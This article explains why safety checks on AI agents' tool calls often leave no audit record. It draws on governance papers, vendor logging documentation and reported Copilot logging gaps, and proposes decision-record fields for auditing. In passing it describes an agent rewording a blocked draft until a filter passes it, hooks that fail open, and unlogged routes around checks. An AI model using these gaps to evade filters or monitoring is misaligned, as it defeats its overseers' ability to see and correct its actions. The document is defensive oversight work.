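# AI safety checks that leave no audit trail

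## What a safety check does and what it leaves behind

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as those that send email, run code or query a database. Most agents run on a large language model, a program that produces text. Text alone can't move money or delete a file, so ordinary software around the model carries out these actions. A tool call is a request in the model's output, written in an agreed format, that names a tool and its arguments (for an email, the recipient, subject and body). The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step.

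An enforcement check is any component that decides, between a request and its execution, whether a tool call or an output may go ahead. It may be a fixed rule (no payments above a set sum), a classifier (a model that scores text for some kind of risk), a sandbox limit that closes off parts of the machine, or a person who has to click "approve". Its result is a verdict: allow, block, or escalate to a person. Some designs include other outcomes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) adds narrowing the agent's permissions, rolling back an action, and modifying the arguments of a call, which means the action that runs is no longer the one the agent proposed.

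Whether a safety check keeps a record of its verdict is a separate design choice. The check can write a decision record, a stored entry for one verdict that sets out what the agent proposed, what the check decided, under which rule and why. It can also return the verdict to the calling program and store nothing, and nobody would notice the difference at the time. An audit trail consists of decision records in order, together with records of the agent's actions, and lets an outsider establish what happened.

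### One email, two attempts

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The paper leaves the details open, so suppose the email goes to an outside bookkeeper and concerns a disputed invoice. The agent's first draft contains the customer's bank account number, and a check blocks the call to the mail tool. The agent receives an error message, rewrites the email without the number and calls the tool again. This time the check refers the call to a manager, who approves it, and the email goes out. The next day the bookkeeper reports that the email contained the customer's full payment history, which no outsider should have received.

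The company now has to find out what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. If only the sent email survives, the investigator knows its text, its recipient and when it was sent. At least four histories fit this evidence. The mail tool may have bypassed the check. The check may have run and allowed the message at the first attempt. It may have crashed and failed open, which means that actions continue when the component breaks (failing closed would stop them). Or the check may have blocked the message, which was then rewritten and approved. These histories call for different repairs, which are, in order, connecting the mail tool to the check, tightening the rule, changing the failure setting, and reviewing retries and the approval step.

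Now suppose that the check recorded every verdict. The times and rule numbers are illustrative.

| Time | Proposed call | Verdict | Rule and reason | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Email to bookkeeper, draft 1 | Block | Rule 7: no account numbers to outside addresses; number found in body | Content filter |
| 14:03 | Email to bookkeeper, draft 2 | Escalate | Rule 9: outside mail based on customer records needs a person's approval | Policy rule |
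| 14:09 | Email to bookkeeper, draft 2 | Allow | Approval under rule 9 | Account manager, by name |

From these entries, the stored text of both drafts, and an action record of the sending, the investigator can tell that the filter worked as written. No rule covered payment histories, so the only protection left was the manager, who let the email through. Responsibility therefore shifts away from the agent and towards the rule-writers and the approval step. Only a record of what the approval screen displayed would show whether the manager knew, when approving the email, that the check had blocked an earlier draft.

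### What goes missing

The most basic problem is that no one can tell later whether the check ran at all. This remains true if the check records only what it blocks, because an email with no entry may have passed the check, or the check may never have run on it. Nian and colleagues have a similar problem in their measurements. They count the recorded phases in an agent's run, but the count alone cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest marking the start and end of each phase explicitly, but leave the problem open.

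Even an investigator who knows that the check ran may not know what it received. Aegis, a checking program from the same research group, extracts the text from a call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and compares it with the configured policies. If the payment history had been in an attached image, a scan like this might have had nothing to read, and the email in the bookkeeper's inbox would not show that. It is just as easy to lose track of which rules the check applied. Running yesterday's email through the check again shows only how today's rules treat it, and someone may have tightened them since the original check.

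An agent whose draft is blocked may revise it as its operators want, for example by removing an account number that a rule forbids, or it may defeat the filter by rewording the message until it passes. Both leave a blocked draft followed by a successful one. Nian and colleagues point out that without the blocked draft, an auditor cannot tell a clean execution from a retry that got around the policy. The check itself may not help, because Tallam notes that existing policy engines decide each request independently, by design. Such an engine treats the second draft as a new request, so unless another component keeps the history, only stored records connect the two attempts.

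An investigator needs the input and the rule to tell whether the verdict on a single email was right, and many verdicts to judge the check as a whole. In its developers' test, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The numbers are small and the attacks were hand-picked, but the developers could count the errors because they knew the correct answer for each call and kept the verdicts. In daily use there is no list of correct answers, and the nearest substitute is to review a sample of real verdicts together with their inputs.

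Lampson (2004) observed in *Computer Security in the Real World* that people notice too little access immediately, because they cannot get their work done, but don't notice too much access until there is an audit or an obvious attack. The same should hold for agents. Employees will complain about a check that blocks their invoices, but one that lets payment histories through will draw no complaints until a bookkeeper objects.

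Finally, the check doesn't record who approved the message. The agent sends mail on behalf of an employee, so the message carries the employee's name regardless of who approved it, or whether anyone did. A record would expose the person who approved the message, but it would also protect the employee, who otherwise can't show that the decision was the manager's.

Later analysis can fill few of these gaps. An analyst may be able to infer some missing details from the surviving text, such as which of several agents wrote it. But Nian and colleagues note that no analysis can recover a field that is missing from every entry and left no trace in the surviving content.

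### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, which people ordinarily conflate. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether the system followed the rules and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make that judgement possible. In auditing, a person or a program reconstructs the system's behaviour, compares it with policy and assigns responsibility.

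A company can commission an audit of the bookkeeper's email the morning after, with good auditors and full cooperation, and still learn nothing, because the system had to be auditable at 14:02 the day before. Rule 9 requires a person to approve outside mail based on customer records. An auditor who applies it to the record can find that the system complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is not sufficient to decide. With only the sent email, the result is undecidable. This does not show that the system complied, though a company might be tempted to report it as "no violation found".

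The paper draws its main claim from this, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, and it divides auditability into five measurable dimensions. It also asserts that most agent systems deployed today do not allow confident answers to the investigator's questions. This second claim has weaker support. The authors used their own tool to scan six open-source projects for security flaws, and treated the flaws as a sign that auditability was probably missing too. They examined no commercial deployments, which may have internal records that public code does not reveal.

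### Why a log or a dashboard is not enough

The logs a system already keeps are usually debugging logs, which developers write to find faults and which record what a programmer expected to need. A line showing that the mail tool ran at 14:09 and returned no error is useful for debugging, but it doesn't include either draft, the rule applied or the approver. In many systems, an administrator can also edit or delete that line without leaving a trace.

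A transcript comes closer. It stores the sequence of an agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results in one run, so it would normally include both drafts and the error message after the block. But it records the run from the agent's side. It shows what the classifier received, which version of the rule applied and who was at the approval screen only if the check passes that information back.

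Monitoring dashboards serve the people who keep a system running, who may need only a count of blocked calls per hour for that work. Nian and colleagues grant that such tools are useful infrastructure, but object that a dashboard can display prompts and tool names while omitting approvals, the caller's identity and any protection against alteration. They find a similar gap in AgentSpec and AGrail, two research systems that stop agent actions at runtime. Both keep the course of a run in memory but store no durable audit record. Tallam describes audit as producing evidence for the auditor, the regulator and the incident responder, rather than "logging tagged for compliance". These readers were not present for the events they review, and may have reason to doubt the account of the people who were.

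### An old pairing in computer security

The same problem arose in computer security when several users first shared one machine. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) proposed a mechanism he called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. An enforcement check does much the same for an agent's tool calls. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough to analyze and test completely.

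Keeping a record is not among them. The companion volume, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), discusses audit under the name of security surveillance and warns that people were in danger of overlooking it. Existing audit schemes, mostly adapted from accounting, were too inflexible to detect a breach or assess the damage. How best to improve on them was "not yet well understood", so the panel put the work into its exploratory research programme rather than the main development plan. A workshop in California that December covered both access control and audit, with a separate working group for each, as Reed and Branstad record in *Controlled Accessibility Workshop Report*.

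The US Department of Defense (1985) published criteria for grading trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book, which required that actions affecting security be traceable to the responsible party. A system with access controls but no audit trail could reach no higher than class C1, which was one step above "minimal protection" and meant for cooperating users whose data were equally sensitive. To reach C2, it also had to keep an audit trail, protected from modification and unauthorised destruction, that recorded the date and time of each event, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded.

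That list has no field for the reason, which Lampson adds two decades later. He calls authentication (who is asking), authorization (who may do what) and auditing the gold standard of security. His diagram of access control attaches an audit log to the guard, his word for the reference monitor, and he defines auditing as reviewing the guard's decisions "so that later it's possible to figure out what happened and why". If the guard looks up names on a list, an investigator can fairly easily reconstruct the reason for a decision, provided someone has kept the list as it stood that day. A classifier that scores a draft email has no such list, so unless the system records the reason along with the verdict, the investigator may have to guess.

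## Finding the checks that leave no record

The company in the email example had a content filter, a policy rule and a manager to account for. A working agent may pass through more checks, and several parties own them: the provider (which supplies the AI system), the deployer (which uses it) and perhaps a cloud company that hosts the model. Someone making an inventory of these checks starts by following a single tool call from the model's output to its effect in the world and writing down every point at which something could have stopped it.

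### Where verdicts are made

For an agent that sends mail, the walk gives a list like this one.

| Where the verdict is made | Example | Who usually holds the record, if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's classifiers | A scan of a web page for hidden instructions | The provider |
| The model itself | A refusal to write the email | Whoever stores the transcript |
| The agent framework | A permission setting, or a script that runs before each tool call | The deployer, if it has switched logging on |
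| A policy gateway | A separate program through which tool calls must pass | The deployer |
| Sandbox and network limits | A refused connection to an unlisted address | The deployer's IT department or the cloud host |
| Human approval | A dialogue box with an "allow" button | The deployer, if the framework exports approvals |

Tallam divides the same system into a reasoning plane, which decides whether an action is acceptable, and four planes that carry out the decision: network, identity, endpoint (the machine the agent runs on) and data. This division is a useful cross-check because it includes the login system, which can refuse a credential, and the database, which can refuse a query. People who start from the agent's side easily forget both. Tallam describes the usual arrangement as one in which each plane authorises actions independently, with only part of the context. Any log a plane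 keeps will be just as incomplete.

A model refusal is the only entry in the table that no separate component issues. The model writes that it won't send the email, so the refusal appears in the transcript as ordinary text, and a search for blocked calls will miss it.

Records of the provider's own checks may well exist, but the provider holds them. Cowork, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that does office work on a user's files and applications, runs safety checks on every action it takes in a browser. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, these checks can see the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy of it in its record of the check. The deployer's inventory should list any such record as held by the provider.

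The inventory also needs a column for the tools that each check does not cover. Cowork's network limits, for example, don't apply to its web search and web fetch tools, or to tools connected through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services). A call that bypasses a check doesn't appear in that check's log. Changes to the network limits also take effect only in new sessions, so the settings page may show rules that a running session has never applied.

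Cowork's users can switch during a session from approving actions themselves to letting a classifier approve them. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* describes event records that distinguish manual from automatic approval. Without that distinction, an investigator who saw "allow" in a record would have little way to tell whether a person had reviewed the action.

### The four-entry test

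A settings page doesn't show what a check records when it breaks, so it is more reliable to trigger each outcome on purpose and then look for the entries. The tester gives every check a call it should allow, a call it should block, a timeout and an error. For the content filter that enforced rule 7, the ban on account numbers in outside mail, the test might look like this, using an external mailbox that the tester controls.

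| Trigger | How to produce it | Entry to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Known allow | Send a harmless email to the test mailbox | An allow from the filter |
| Known block | Add a made-up account number | A block that cites rule 7 |
| Timeout | Pause the filter's server and send again | A timeout, and whether the call went ahead |
| Error | Make the filter return a garbled reply | An error, distinct from a block, and whether the call went ahead |

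The tester puts a different nonsense phrase in each email to make its log entries easy to find. The tester also checks the mailbox to see whether the filter fails open, letting emails through after the timeout and the error, or fails closed, blocking them. The log may be wrong about this. A copy of the system is the right place for these tests, because if the filter fails open, pausing it on the live system lets real emails through unchecked.

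A missing entry may also mean that the check wrote a record that never arrived. Before blaming the check, the tester should confirm that any records are arriving at all. For its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic suggests looking for a count that the program emits whenever a session starts. If the script that supplies Claude Code's login details to the log server fails, the server receives nothing from that session until the script works again. Anthropic also warns that Cowork lets an administrator save a log-server address that breaks its rules for cloud sessions, and that those sessions then send no events. An earlier version of the same guidance said that the sandbox's network limit silently dropped log traffic to any address not on its list of allowed addresses, so one enforcement check could discard the records of the others. Cowork now adds the log server to that list automatically.

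*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes a test of this kind on Microsoft's tool for building agents. Knowles, who works for the monitoring company Datadog, created an agent, carried out administrative actions that Microsoft listed as logged, and searched the log after 30 minutes and again after 24 hours. Four kinds of action left no entry: changing the agent's authentication, changing its conversation log settings, sharing it and publishing it. Someone with editing rights could therefore have opened the agent to anonymous users, switched off the record of their conversations, published the new version and extracted the agent's data from outside, with no audit entry for any of those steps.

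Microsoft rated the fault "important" and had fixed the logging by early October 2025, when a retest found all four kinds of entry. By mid-November two of the four had become unreliable again, appearing only sometimes or not at all. Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they could not reproduce the problem. For a fifth discrepancy, Microsoft replied that the event was logging as intended and changed the documentation to match.

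Because faults like these are intermittent, running each trigger once is not enough. If a check loses one entry in ten at random, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and it takes 22 runs to bring that chance below 10%. The test also has to be repeated after every update to the agent or the check, because the entries that Knowles confirmed in October had gone missing again a month later.

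### Allows that leave no entry

The best-documented case of an unrecorded "allow" decision involves Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads files on a user's behalf in Microsoft's office programs. Microsoft says its audit records include who used Copilot, when and where, and references to the files it accessed to produce an answer.

In July 2025 Zack Korman, whom heise online's *AI assistant* identifies as the technology chief of a software startup, discovered that those references could be missing from the log. He describes the flaw in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, published on the site of Pistachio, the security-training company where he worked. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, Copilot produced the summary and the log showed no access to the file. This worked on any file, including ones that the user had never opened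 through Copilot. Korman found the flaw by accident while trying to trigger log entries for a product that his company was developing. He noticed that the entries came unreliably and concluded that ordinary users must be losing entries unintentionally.

Korman reported the behaviour at once, and Microsoft told him a full fix would go out on 17 August. By his account, Microsoft classed the flaw as "important" but not "critical". It declined to assign a CVE number, the industry's standard identifier for security flaws, because customers would receive the fix automatically. On a call on 14 August, it told him it had no plans to inform them. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, also records that Microsoft patched the flaw without notifying customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury,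 technology chief of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year before.

Microsoft's reasoning fits an ordinary software flaw, where the danger ends once everyone has the patch, but it fits a logging flaw badly because the patch does not restore the lost entries. A company that investigates a leak from early 2025 and finds no logged Copilot access to a file may take that as evidence that nobody used Copilot to read it. Only a notice from Microsoft would have warned the company against that inference. Pistachio raises the same objection on behalf of organisations that rely on the log to comply with US health-privacy law.

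### Errors, blocks and missing reasons

Cowork's event records nearly pass the four-entry test. When a classifier decides on a tool call, the event includes one of four values defined by Anthropic: "allow"; "block"; "no_verdict", if the check ran but gave no usable answer; and "unavailable", if it could not run or finish. Cowork denies the call in the last two cases, so this check fails closed, and the log normally shows that it failed. But a check that breaks partway through can also end as "block", so a sudden rise in blocks might mean an attack, a stricter rule or a faulty classifier. Older versions of the desktop app don't send the value, so the test should include the oldest version still in use.

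By default, the event also omits the name of the classifier's rule. To get it, the deployer must turn on the capture of tool details, a setting that administrators have to install on each user's device. The setting also exports the commands, file paths and web addresses the agent used, which is a decent privacy reason to leave it off. But with it off, someone investigating the bookkeeper's email would learn that a classifier had stopped draft 1, but not that it did so because of an account number.

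Checks that deployers write themselves tend instead to fail open, meaning that the action goes ahead when the check breaks. Claude Code accepts hooks, which are scripts or other handlers that run at set moments, such as before each tool call, when they can deny the call. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic specified that a script blocks a call by exiting with code 2, and that Claude Code carries on after any other error code. A hook that crashes with code 1 on an unexpected input therefore lets the call through. Anthropic's current reference describes the same outcome when a hook calls an MCP tool and the tool returns an error or its server is not connected. Anthropic advises using the permission system, rather than a hook's command filter, to enforce a hard allow or deny.

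A hook can also allow a call by making no decision. If it ends normally and returns nothing, the call moves on to the ordinary permission settings. Unless its author added a line that writes to a log, a hook that examined a thousand commands and blocked none may leave the same evidence as a hook that never ran. A small naming mistake is enough to keep a hook from running. For example, a hook meant for every tool of an MCP server called "memory" needs a pattern that ends with a wildcard. Without the wildcard, the pattern matches no tool and the hook never fires. Testing the hook with a call it is known to block can distinguish the two cases, because the call goes through if the hook doesn't run.

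Sandbox and network limits tend to leave the vaguest traces. When a firewall refuses a connection, the agent may see only an ordinary network error, so the transcript looks as if a website was down. To find out whether the connection was blocked, someone has to match the time of the error against the firewall's log, which another department may keep.

### What vendors leave out by design

The gaps so far are faults or side effects, but vendors also deliberately exclude some agent activity from their logs and document the exclusions, which change quickly. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* stated that Cowork activity did not appear in the audit logs, the data exports or the Compliance API, which business customers use to retrieve records. It told customers who needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work. That August, Anthropic's *Compliance API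 coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced that transcripts from both agents were now available through the API. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a security vendor's guide last updated in September, confirms the change but adds that the audit log still does not cover Cowork. For ordinary chats, the exported log contains only identifiers, not titles or content, according to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*.

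Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* excludes Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud, sessions under a zero-retention agreement, and sessions in which a developer signed in with an API key or reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud. The same work by the same agent may or may not leave a retrievable transcript, depending on how the developer logged in. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's platform get no prompts or responses through the Compliance API and have to save them themselves.

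The cloud host may not have the missing records either. SenseOn, another security vendor, reports that Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI do not log prompts and responses by default, although Bedrock does record who made a call and when. If a company runs Claude Code through Bedrock and has changed no settings, its only record of the prompts and responses may be the transcript files on its developers' machines.

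Where transcripts are available, they omit the model's reasoning text and the system prompt (standing instructions from the deployer or provider), and replace images and PDFs with a short placeholder that shows none of their contents. Transcripts also cover only what passed between the agent and Anthropic's servers, so a change on the user's machine appears only if a tool call or its result mentions it. When Anthropic's system cannot supply a session from a user's machine, an auditor cannot tell why from the response, because the system returns the same "not found" message whether the session never existed, belongs to an organisation whose sessions the auditor is not allowed to read, ran under zero retention, or has passed its storage limit.

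The event stream carries the classifier's verdicts separately from the transcripts. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* says the stream sends no data until an administrator sets up a destination. For Cowork sessions started on the web or a phone, the stream carries only metadata. To see both a draft and its verdict, a deployer must have both systems running beforehand and match their records by user and time. Anthropic warns that the event stream does not replace audit logging for compliance purposes.

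Other coding agents have similar exclusions. Cline emits events only if someone has enabled their export. In Claude Code, a settings file in a code repository can turn off log export unless the administrator has locked that setting. GitHub's audit log for its Copilot coding assistant covers subscription changes and what agents do on the GitHub website. It excludes sessions on a developer's own machine, including the prompts typed there. GitHub mentions that some companies use custom hooks to send events from these sessions to their own log.

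GitHub has begun to close this gap. *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (July 2026) describes a continuous feed of session data to a log system of the customer's choice. The preview is open to enterprises whose staff use company-managed accounts or whose data GitHub stores in a chosen region. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists the fields of each record, including the user, the time, the body of the request or response, and a flag for bodies too long to store in full. There is no field for a check's verdict. If a check on the developer's machine blocked a command, an investigator would have to search for evidence of it in the body text, which may not contain any.

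### How common the gap is

Tests and documentation reveal gaps one product at a time. Nian and colleagues instead compared eleven approaches from the research literature on five points: whether a record shows what the agent did, whether it covers every phase of the run, whether an auditor can decide compliance from it, whether it identifies who was responsible, and whether it resists alteration. No approach covers all five. AgentSpec and AGrail, the two enforcement tools in the comparison, gate actions but don't keep a durable record or trace responsibility.

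Only two of the eleven approaches protect their records against alteration. These appear to be a scheme of signed tokens that let a user delegate authority to an agent, and a log whose entries are cryptographically linked so that later changes can be detected. The tokens cover only the moment of authorisation, and the log covers a model's training and deployment but not an agent's tool calls, so neither would have preserved the verdicts on the bookkeeper's email. However, Nian and colleagues rated each approach on what its paper specifies or implements. A company that uses AgentSpec in a product can add its own log, which the survey's ratings would not reflect.

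Agent Audit is a program that scans source code for known patterns of weakness without running it. Its developers used it on six open-source projects: OpenHands, SWE-agent, CodeAct, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and Generative Agents. It reported 617 security findings, grading 269 as critical and placing 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without validating it.

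None of these findings is a missing log entry. Nian and colleagues argue that security is a prerequisite because a tool that takes unchecked input cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions, and agents that don't authenticate one another cannot show which of them was responsible. This is partly right, since an attacker who can run commands through a tool can perhaps also edit the log. But a program may pass dangerous commands straight to the operating system and still record every one accurately, and a well-secured program may record nothing. A "critical" grade measures how much harm an attacker could do, not how much evidence would survive.

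Some of the 617 findings may be false alarms. When the group ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, an automatic filter set aside 615 of the 680 findings (90.4%) as likely false alarms. Most of these flagged privileges that OpenClaw grants its extensions on purpose. Of the remaining 65, 31 were confirmed problems and 34 still needed a person to look at them. OpenClaw is an unusual project, so this rate does not apply to the other six projects.

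Nian and colleagues leave open whether a scanner could predict missing records by looking for tool calls with no logging beside them. A deployer with the source code can already do a crude version of this by hand, searching for every place where the program executes a tool and checking whether it logs anything there. The search may find checks, and ways around them, that were missing from the list. Each of those still needs the four triggers, because code that writes a log entry doesn't guarantee that the entry arrives.

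## What to record about each decision

A check can write an entry every time it runs and still leave an investigator with little to work with. For example, the entry "14:09, mail tool, allow" shows that a check let something through but leaves almost every question about the bookkeeper's email unanswered.

A decision record that answers those questions needs nine fields. The table fills them in with illustrative details for the verdict at 14:09, when the account manager approved the second draft.

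| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the 14:09 verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, with full arguments | What was about to happen? | Send email: bookkeeper's address, subject line, complete text of draft 2 |
| Chain of requests | Who asked for it, and through whom? | Employee, then office agent, then mail tool |
| Rule and its version | Which rule applied, in which wording? | Rule 9, version 4 |
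| Input to the check | What was the decision based on? | Copy of the approval screen: recipient, subject, first 20 lines; no mention of an earlier block |
| Verdict and reason | What was the decision, and why? | Allow; "bookkeeper needs this for the dispute" |
| Human approver | Which person decided? | Account manager, by name and login |
| Time | In what order did things happen? | Request 14:03:20; screen opened 14:08:51; approval 14:09:02 |
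| Outcome | Did the action take place? | Mail server accepted the message at 14:09:04 |
| Links to earlier attempts | Had the agent tried this before? | Draft 1, blocked at 14:02 under rule 7 |

With this record, investigators can see that the manager had the screen open for eleven seconds and that it showed 20 lines of a longer email. If the payment history began further down, the manager approved text the screen never displayed, and much of the fault lies with whoever designed the screen.

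Some of these fields take more work than the table suggests. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a call to a database but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor can't tell what the agent asked for or received. If a check can rewrite a call, the record needs both the original and the rewritten arguments. In Tallam's example, an agent requests a finance document, and a rule changes the request so that personal details come back as placeholders. An investigator who saw only the rewritten call would think the agent had asked for the placeholders itself.

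Logs can easily lose the chain of requests when agents delegate. In another of Nian and colleagues' examples, agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log shows B's call, but not that A started the task or that B picked the add-on while running. Tallam finds the same weakness in the common login protocols that let one program act for another, because they keep only the last link of the chain.

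In Tallam's design, every link carries its own set of permissions, and the agent at the end may do only what all the links allow (the intersection of the sets). Suppose an employee may read customer records and email outsiders, but gives a planning agent only the permission to read records. A mail agent working for the planner then can't email outsiders, even if its own account permits it. To confirm that the system respected this limit, an auditor needs the permissions at each link and when each expired, as well as the names.

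An "allow" decision doesn't prove that the action took place, so the outcome needs its own field. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes a reusable design called the Action Audit Trail, which writes one entry before each action and another after it, or an error entry if the action fails. A "before" entry with no later entry suggests that the action was interrupted. The design calls for recording each tool call's parameters, the request that triggered it, the agent's reasoning and the time.

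Yu's sample code stores much less than that. Its "before" entry has the time, the session, the function's name and a label for the phase, but no parameters. Its error entry has the function's name, the phase and the error message, but leaves everything else, including the time and the session, at default values. The code is a sketch in a short paper and the omissions are easy to fix, but a developer who copied it would get error entries that couldn't be matched to a session. Yu also observes that current agent frameworks log inconsistently and scatter their permission checks across the code of individual tools. Yu proposes attaching the audit code to every tool from outside, so that the tool's author can't forget it.

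The last field, the link to earlier attempts, shows when an entry that would otherwise look unrelated is a retry. Tallam extends the link to the request that started the work, the record of the agent that delegated it, and the record of any tool further down the chain. An auditor can then tell from one record which others should exist, even if they have been lost. A correction is a new record that refers to the old one.

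### Scoring a record on five dimensions

Nian and colleagues derive their five dimensions of auditability from what an audit has to provide: the action taken, its context, a finding on compliance, the party responsible, and some assurance that the evidence is genuine. Each dimension has two metrics, one for whether the evidence exists and one for its quality.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
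|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Coverage: share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all. Fidelity: share of the fields needed to reconstruct an action, averaged over the recorded actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Phase coverage: share of the run's phases that the record shows. Gap burden: total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time |
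| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the system complied? | Decidable share: share of rules for which the record yields an answer. Detection latency: time from a violation until the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Completeness: share of relevant actions with an unbroken chain of responsibility. Depth: average number of links recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | A four-level scale of protection against alteration, and the time it takes to verify the record |

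In an invented example, an agent takes 20 actions that matter to some policy, and 18 of them appear in the record, so coverage is 18/20, or 0.90. Reconstructing an action takes five fields, and each of the 18 entries has four, so fidelity is 4/5, or 0.80. Fidelity leaves out the two missing actions, so it slightly overstates how complete the record is. Over all 20 actions, the record holds 72 of the 100 fields an auditor would want. The company also has ten rules, and for three of them an auditor must know who approved an action. The software never stored that, so the decidable share is 7/10, or 0.70.

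Responsibility can be scored on the same 20 actions. If the record traces 12 of them back to the employee who started the work, completeness is 0.60, even if the other six entries name the agent that ran the tool. Phase coverage can be scored on the bookkeeper's email, whose history had five phases (reading the customer records, the blocked attempt, the rewrite, the approval and the sending). A log that shows only the first and last phases scores 0.40.

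Phase coverage alone can't show how large a gap in the record is. Nian and colleagues point out that a phase coverage of 0.90 may mean that the record lacks a single step or one phase a thousand steps long, two cases that gap burden distinguishes.

A company should know the weaknesses of these metrics before it reports its scores. Coverage divides by the number of actions that really took place, which has to come from a source other than the record being tested, such as a trial run in which the tester triggers every action on purpose. The company also chooses which actions count as relevant. By convention, a run with no relevant actions scores a perfect 1 for coverage and fidelity, so declaring fewer actions relevant can make the record look better. Each action also counts equally, so a log that captured 19 harmless look-ups but missed the one email to the bookkeeper would score 0.95 for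 coverage.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if seven of these measures, including the level of integrity protection, reach thresholds that the deployer sets. They acknowledge that they offer no guidance on where to set those thresholds. Until there is such guidance, the scores are more useful for comparing two versions of the same system than for certifying either.

### When a missing field makes a rule undecidable

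The three undecidable rules in the example illustrate Nian and colleagues' Proposition 1. If a rule needs a field that no relevant record holds, nobody can decide whether the system complied with that rule, however much else the system logs. This follows because deciding the rule requires every field on its list. The auditor may gather these fields from any entry that bears on the case, including a separate entry for the approval, but if a field is missing from all of those entries, combining them cannot supply it.

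This result is useful in practice, although the paper describes it as not deep and it follows almost directly from the definition of "decidable". If the company in the example logged ten times as many events, its decidable share would stay at 0.70. Storing one more field, the approver's login, could raise it to 1.0 for future runs. Measuring fidelity would not have revealed the missing field, because fidelity covers the fields needed to reconstruct an action's effect, and an email has the same effect whoever approved it. A record with perfect fidelity can therefore still leave three rules in ten undecidable.

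It makes sense to work out what to record from the rules themselves. Rule 9, for example, requires a person to approve outside mail based on customer records. To check whether the rule was followed, an auditor needs to know whether the recipient was outside the company, whether the agent had drawn on customer records, who approved the message, and whether they approved it before it was sent. If a company makes a list like this for each of its rules and merges the lists, it has the minimum that its decision records must contain. The list for rule 9 already includes where the text of the message came from, which a mail log would never contain.

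In some cases, the definition is stricter than an auditor needs. Suppose a rule requires outside mail to have an approver and contain no account numbers. If the stored text contains an account number, the message broke the rule, whoever approved it. Under the formal definition, though, the rule is still undecidable if the approver is missing from the record. Splitting it into two rules, one for the approver and one for account numbers, solves the problem.

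Nian and colleagues also limit their scheme to rules that a program can check from recorded fields. As an example of a rule it doesn't cover, they give "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer". Much of what went wrong with the bookkeeper's email is also outside the scheme, because a program can't determine from any list of fields whether a payment history was more than the bookkeeper needed. A person has to judge that, and needs the full text in the record to do so.

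### Replaying a verdict

In its simplest form, rule 7 looks for a run of digits in the format of an account number. Anyone with the draft and the wording of the rule can work out the verdict again by hand. Tallam makes the decision procedure of the five-plane architecture deterministic so that an auditor can rerun a contested decision on the same inputs and get the same verdict.

The record has to include every input to the decision. Tallam's procedure reads the chain of requests, the proposed action, the policy, and the session state, meaning what the agent has done so far. One rule in Tallam's example forbids an agent that has read finance documents from writing to an externally shared folder in the same session. The evidence record that Tallam defines has no component for session state, so it is not enough to reproduce a decision that depends on earlier events, although Tallam asserts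 that the recorded chain, action and policy clauses are sufficient. The auditor would have to rebuild the state from every previous record of the session, and one lost record could reverse the result. Storing a copy of the relevant state in each record avoids this. Each record should also include the exact time, because the procedure begins by discarding expired permissions.

A classifier gives a draft a score, such as 0.62 for the risk that the text contains private financial data, and the surrounding software blocks the draft if the score is above a threshold, such as 0.60. To replay the decision, an auditor needs the score, the threshold, the model version and the exact input.

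The threshold needs its own entry because an administrator can change it without changing the model. At 0.65 the same draft would have gone through. The score shows how close the decision was, which matters when someone reviews many decisions. If all the invoices blocked in a month scored between 0.60 and 0.63, that suggests the threshold is badly placed. Scores near 0.99 suggest that the invoices do contain something they shouldn't. The exact input may differ from the email because the software may cut a long message to a fixed length, strip out its formatting or add earlier messages before the classifier runs.

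Suppose an investigator runs the stored email through the classifier three months later and gets 0.41, which differs from the recorded score. If the record includes the model version and the exact input, the investigator can check whether either has changed. Without them, the investigator can't tell whether the discrepancy comes from a provider update, a difference in the text or a false entry in the record.

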